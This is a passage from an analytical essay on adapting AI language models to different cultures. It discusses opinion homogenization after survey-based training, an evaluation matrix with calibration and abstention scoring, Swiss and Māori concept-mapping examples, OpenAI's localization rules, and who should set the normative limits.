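| | Arabic version: score on Arabic, Korean posts | Korean version: score on Arabic, Korean posts | C-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | 60, 30 | 30, 60 | 1.00 |
| Identical | 45, 45 | 45, 45 | 1.00 |
| Mixed up | 30, 60 | 40, 48 | 0.78 |

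Two identical versions get a perfect score, even though they are completely homogeneous. A low C-DIST means the versions differ in the wrong way. The experiment does show that a country's survey answers are a poor guide to which posts offend people there. This is not very surprising, since how much Jordanians value family doesn't indicate which insults they consider serious.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, provide better evidence of homogenization. They trained six small models on survey answers from 14 countries, then had each model answer 31 questions in the role of people it hadn't seen, such as a female teacher in China. They measured *alignment* (how closely the answers matched those of the real respondents) and *diversity* (how much the answers differed between people from different countries). Training raised alignment in every model but reduced diversity.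 Diversity was 37.9 for the human respondents and 17.5 to 31.2 for the models before this training, and it fell below 11 in every model afterward. One version of Gemma 2 dropped to 0.5, which means it gave almost the same answers whichever country the person was from.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a tendency of neural networks to learn simple internal representations. The way of choosing and scoring answers may explain part of it. Suppose 60% of a country's people choose A and 40% choose B, and the model knows nothing that distinguishes them. If it gives A and B at random in the right proportions, it is correct in

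0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of cases. If it always answers A, it is correct in 60%. Whenever a majority is short of unanimous, ignoring the minority scores better than reproducing the real split. OG-MAR's tests measure individual accuracy too, so they would also reward a system for flattening a country's opinions. To rule this out, Seo and colleagues could compare the spread of OG-MAR's answers in each country with the spread in the survey.

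### The evaluation matrix

Zaghouani proposes testing models directly on political concepts, using an evaluation matrix that lists what to test, what a failure would look like and how to measure it. (There are nine dimensions according to the text, but only eight in the table.) Four of the dimensions bear most directly on concept mappings.

| Dimension | What evaluators do |
|---|---|
| Ontology alignment | Have experts judge how the model relates concepts, and report how often the experts agree that two concepts are equivalent |
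| Calibration | Compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, and record when it declines to answer |
| Democratic safety | Compare error rates between groups of speakers |
| Contestability | Track appeals, how long corrections take and whether the same mistakes return |

The others cover indirect speech, genres, robustness across languages and dialects, and whether the output preserves meaning and dissent. Zaghouani would weight them differently for different uses. A city that summarises a public consultation should care most about preserving what people meant, and a research team comparing countries about ontology alignment and calibration.

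Calibration has a standard measure, the *expected calibration error*. Evaluators sort a model's N answers into groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k. Suppose a model labels 1,000 Italian comments. It is 90% confident about 600 of them and gets 80% of those right, and it is 60% confident about the other 400 and gets 55% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

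### "Cantonal autonomy" in three languages

Zaghouani illustrates the matrix with Switzerland. *X-stance* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2020) contains 67,000 comments in German, French and Italian from Smartvote, a website that helps Swiss voters compare candidates. Candidates answer questions with "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", and can add a comment. Each candidate's answer serves as the label for the comment, so the label records what the writer meant rather than an outside annotator's guess. A program must work out from the question and comment alone whether the candidate is for or against.

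Zaghouani would use these comments to check whether a program recognizes opposition that a candidate expresses as a rhetorical question, and whether it handles terms like "cantonal autonomy" consistently across languages. Evaluators would also check whether the program is less confident in Italian and whether its errors disproportionately affect speakers of minority languages.

The Italian check is well founded. Vamvas and Sennrich trained an early multilingual model on German and French comments but no Italian ones. It scored 76.8 out of 100 in German, 76.6 in French and 70.2 in Italian. A program equally confident in all three languages would probably be too confident in Italian.

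The check on "cantonal autonomy" is less clear. Zaghouani writes that such terms carry different institutional weight in German-speaking and French-speaking politics, but cites no evidence and doesn't describe the difference. All 26 cantons share one federal constitution, so a model should describe their legal powers the same way in every language. But people's reasons for valuing those powers may differ between language groups. French speakers, for example, might see them partly as protection from a German-speaking majority. An evaluator who tests only for consistency would penalise a model for describing such a difference. The dataset can't show whether the difference exists, since a label of "against" doesn't show what the candidate understands by autonomy.

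The related word *Föderalist* makes a better test. In Swiss politics, a *Föderalist* usually defends the cantons against the central government in Bern, whereas a "federalist" in British debates about the European Union usually wants more power for the centre. If a Swiss candidate comments on a proposed national school curriculum with "I am a *Föderalist*", Swiss readers will take the comment as opposition. A program that had learned the word from British debates could record it as support.

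### One test item and three answers

An item for the ontology part of the matrix could read: "A Swiss candidate calls himself a *Föderalist*. Does the word correspond fully, partly or not at all to 'federalist' as used in British debates about the EU? Is he likely to support a national school curriculum?"

The experts' key has four elements. The words correspond partly. Both refer to dividing power between a centre and its members. They differ in whose power the speaker usually wants to protect or extend. The candidate is probably against the curriculum. This key is itself a small concept mapping, and other people can check it. Here are three possible answers:

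- *Forced equivalence*: "Fully. A federalist wants a stronger central government, so he would probably support it."
- *Partial mapping*: "Partly. Both words concern how a centre and its members share power, but the Swiss word usually means defending the members, so he is probably against it."
- *Abstention*: "The words may differ, and I don't know Swiss usage well enough to answer."

In the scoring below, a correct element earns 1 point, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −2.

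| | Degree of match | Shared meaning | Difference | His position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced equivalence | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Partial mapping | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty determines when a model should abstain. If a wrong answer costs w points and the model has probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p)w is above zero, which means

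p > w / (1 + w)

With a penalty of w = 2, the model should answer if it is more than 67% sure. A penalty of 9 might be reasonable for a moderation system that removes people's posts, and would raise the threshold to 90%.

A developer could avoid every penalty by making a model always abstain. Evaluators therefore need to publish, for each language, the share of items the model answers and its accuracy on those items. A model that answers 95% of items about Germany and 40% of items about Senegal may look equally accurate on both, but it gives Senegalese users much less help.

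Experts will sometimes disagree about the key, and Zaghouani wants developers to record that disagreement as information rather than average it away. Experts who choose the same label may still disagree. Schaffer and Doorenspleet would probably both answer "partly" for *demokaraasi* and "democracy", although they disagree about how much the two share. Asking experts which attributes match would reveal this. The comparison of Chinese, Californian and German contract law used the same method, with the advantage that lawyers could look the rules up.

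Zaghouani has not tried the matrix on a deployed system. He writes that this would require several systems and coordinated work in different language communities. We don't yet know whether experts would agree often enough for the scores to be meaningful, or whether such items would be hard for current models. The *Föderalist* item may well be easy for them. Items about less documented places would be a stricter test.

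### Who writes the key

Experts from outside a community can get its concepts wrong, so Zaghouani wants communities to help select texts, define labels and settle borderline cases. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs signed with the British Crown in 1840, shows how much can depend on a label. In the English text, the chiefs give up "sovereignty", but in the Māori text, which most of them signed, they give up *kāwanatanga*, roughly "governance", and keep *tino rangatiratanga*, roughly "full chiefly authority". New Zealanders still argue about what the chiefs agreed to, so an annotator who labels *kāwanatanga* as "sovereignty" takes the Crown's side, perhaps without knowing about the dispute.

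For Indigenous communities, Zaghouani refers to the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The community should gain from the use of its data and decide who uses it and how. Those who use the data must answer to the community and put its rights and wellbeing first at every stage. For example, a Māori tribe might let researchers test a model on recordings of its meetings but forbid a company to train a commercial product on them. The CARE principles complement the older FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

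CARE and FAIR can conflict. If a community restricts access to a test set, other researchers can't check the results. Zaghouani suggests setting different levels of access, or publishing invented examples when the real data must stay private. Invented examples may leave out the ambiguities that made the real ones useful.

Community labels have other drawbacks. Paying reviewers takes money and reaching agreement takes time, which favours large communities and well-funded projects. If each community defines its own categories, the categories are harder to compare, and somebody still has to write the mappings between them. Members of a community also disagree with each other, and the people easiest for a developer to consult may be officials or established leaders. Where the state controls public speech, a panel may repeat the official meaning. Zaghouani warns against consultation that serves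 only to make a project look legitimate and gives the community no real control.

Experts and surveys are still useful. X-stance shows an inexpensive compromise, in which political scientists write the questions and commenters label their own positions. A similar project on *demokaraasi* could ask Wolof speakers what they meant by the word in their own recorded remarks.

### What OpenAI lets a localized chatbot change

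AI companies already adapt chatbots to countries. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localization may change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a local law requires the company to leave something out, each affected answer must state what kind of information is missing and why. The same goes for anything added. OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and discussing pilots with other countries.

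OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, limits these promises to products that the company offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models, and organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. A shorter list of "red lines" applies everywhere and rules out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic life.

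A project in the United Arab Emirates shows why the distinction could matter. According to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, OpenAI was working on a version fluent in the local Arabic dialect with G42, a company whose chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser. A single unnamed person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials describe the version as one for the country's government in the article's opening, which Amrani (2026) quotes on his blog. It would therefore probably fall outside the promises for consumer products, including the one about the balance of facts, though the details were still open at the time. The global version of ChatGPT was to remain available in the country, with changes where Emirati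 law prohibits certain content.

OpenAI's rule for consumers works well for translation-level and discourse-level adaptation, but it's harder to apply when the concept itself differs. Suppose a student in Dakar asks ChatGPT in Wolof whether her village has *demokaraasi*. An answer only about elections and parties, which the model might give in English, would miss much of her question, but an answer only about neighbours who help one another would differ in substance from the English one. The model can satisfy the rule by explaining both senses, and by doing the same for someone who asks in English about the word's use in Senegal.

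### Who sets the limits

The main objection to ontology-level adaptation is that it can make a model endorse whatever view is locally dominant, including, in some places, that women shouldn't hold office or that criticizing the ruler is a crime. Official doctrine can also be factually wrong. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russia's government maintains that Estonia joined lawfully. If OpenAI adopted each country's curriculum as it stands, a chatbot that describes the occupation correctly in Estonia could repeat the Russian government's false account to users in Russia.

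Leaving a model unadapted doesn't avoid the problem, because the model then applies the concepts of its main sources, which Zaghouani calls an "implicit normative default". A Honduran who gets American legal concepts, or a mourner who loses a post because a program treats *shaheed* as meaning "martyr", is also subject to somebody else's undisclosed norms.

Zaghouani argues that a model can be faithful to a culture without endorsing all its dominant norms, so adaptation should stay within limits such as protecting vulnerable groups and prohibiting incitement. Within those limits, the model should show alternative meanings, express uncertainty or abstain rather than force two concepts into one.

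This is persuasive for questions and explanations. For example, a model asked whether China is a democracy can report both the official definition and the dissidents' without adopting either. It works less well when a system has to act. A moderation program can't just display two meanings of a post, because it has to leave the post up or take it down. If local law treats mockery of the ruler as an insult to the nation and the post's author considers it ordinary criticism, the developer must apply one of these concepts.

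Somebody therefore has to set the outer limits, and Zaghouani doesn't say who. He describes the limits as independent of any single political tradition. Yet he also grants that his matrix rests on normative commitments to inclusive participation and to people's ability to contest decisions, and that these may need renegotiating in political systems with fundamentally different assumptions. These positions are hard to combine, because a government that rejects appeals could ask to renegotiate people's ability to contest decisions, even though that is the protection its citizens need most.

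Each candidate for the job has a weakness. Governments can claim to speak for their people, but some want the adaptation so that they can silence those people. Companies can publish clear rules, but nobody elected them, and OpenAI itself is uneasy about the role. In a March 2026 post about the Model Spec, it wrote that training models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI already does some of this through its red lines. Human rights treaties have wider backing. Most states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression and the right to vote in genuine elections. But China has signed it without ratifying it, the UAE has not signed it, and a treaty is too general to settle whether a particular joke is an insult.

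One reason to keep appeals outside any renegotiation is that every method of checking a concept mapping relies on people who can object to it, whether experts, reviewers or users whose posts were removed. Where they can't object, a developer can't tell whether the model has learned what people mean or what their government wants them to mean. This is a better argument than the claim that appeals belong to no tradition. It gives even someone who cares only about cultural fidelity, and not about liberal democracy, a reason to insist on a route of appeal that the government doesn't control.
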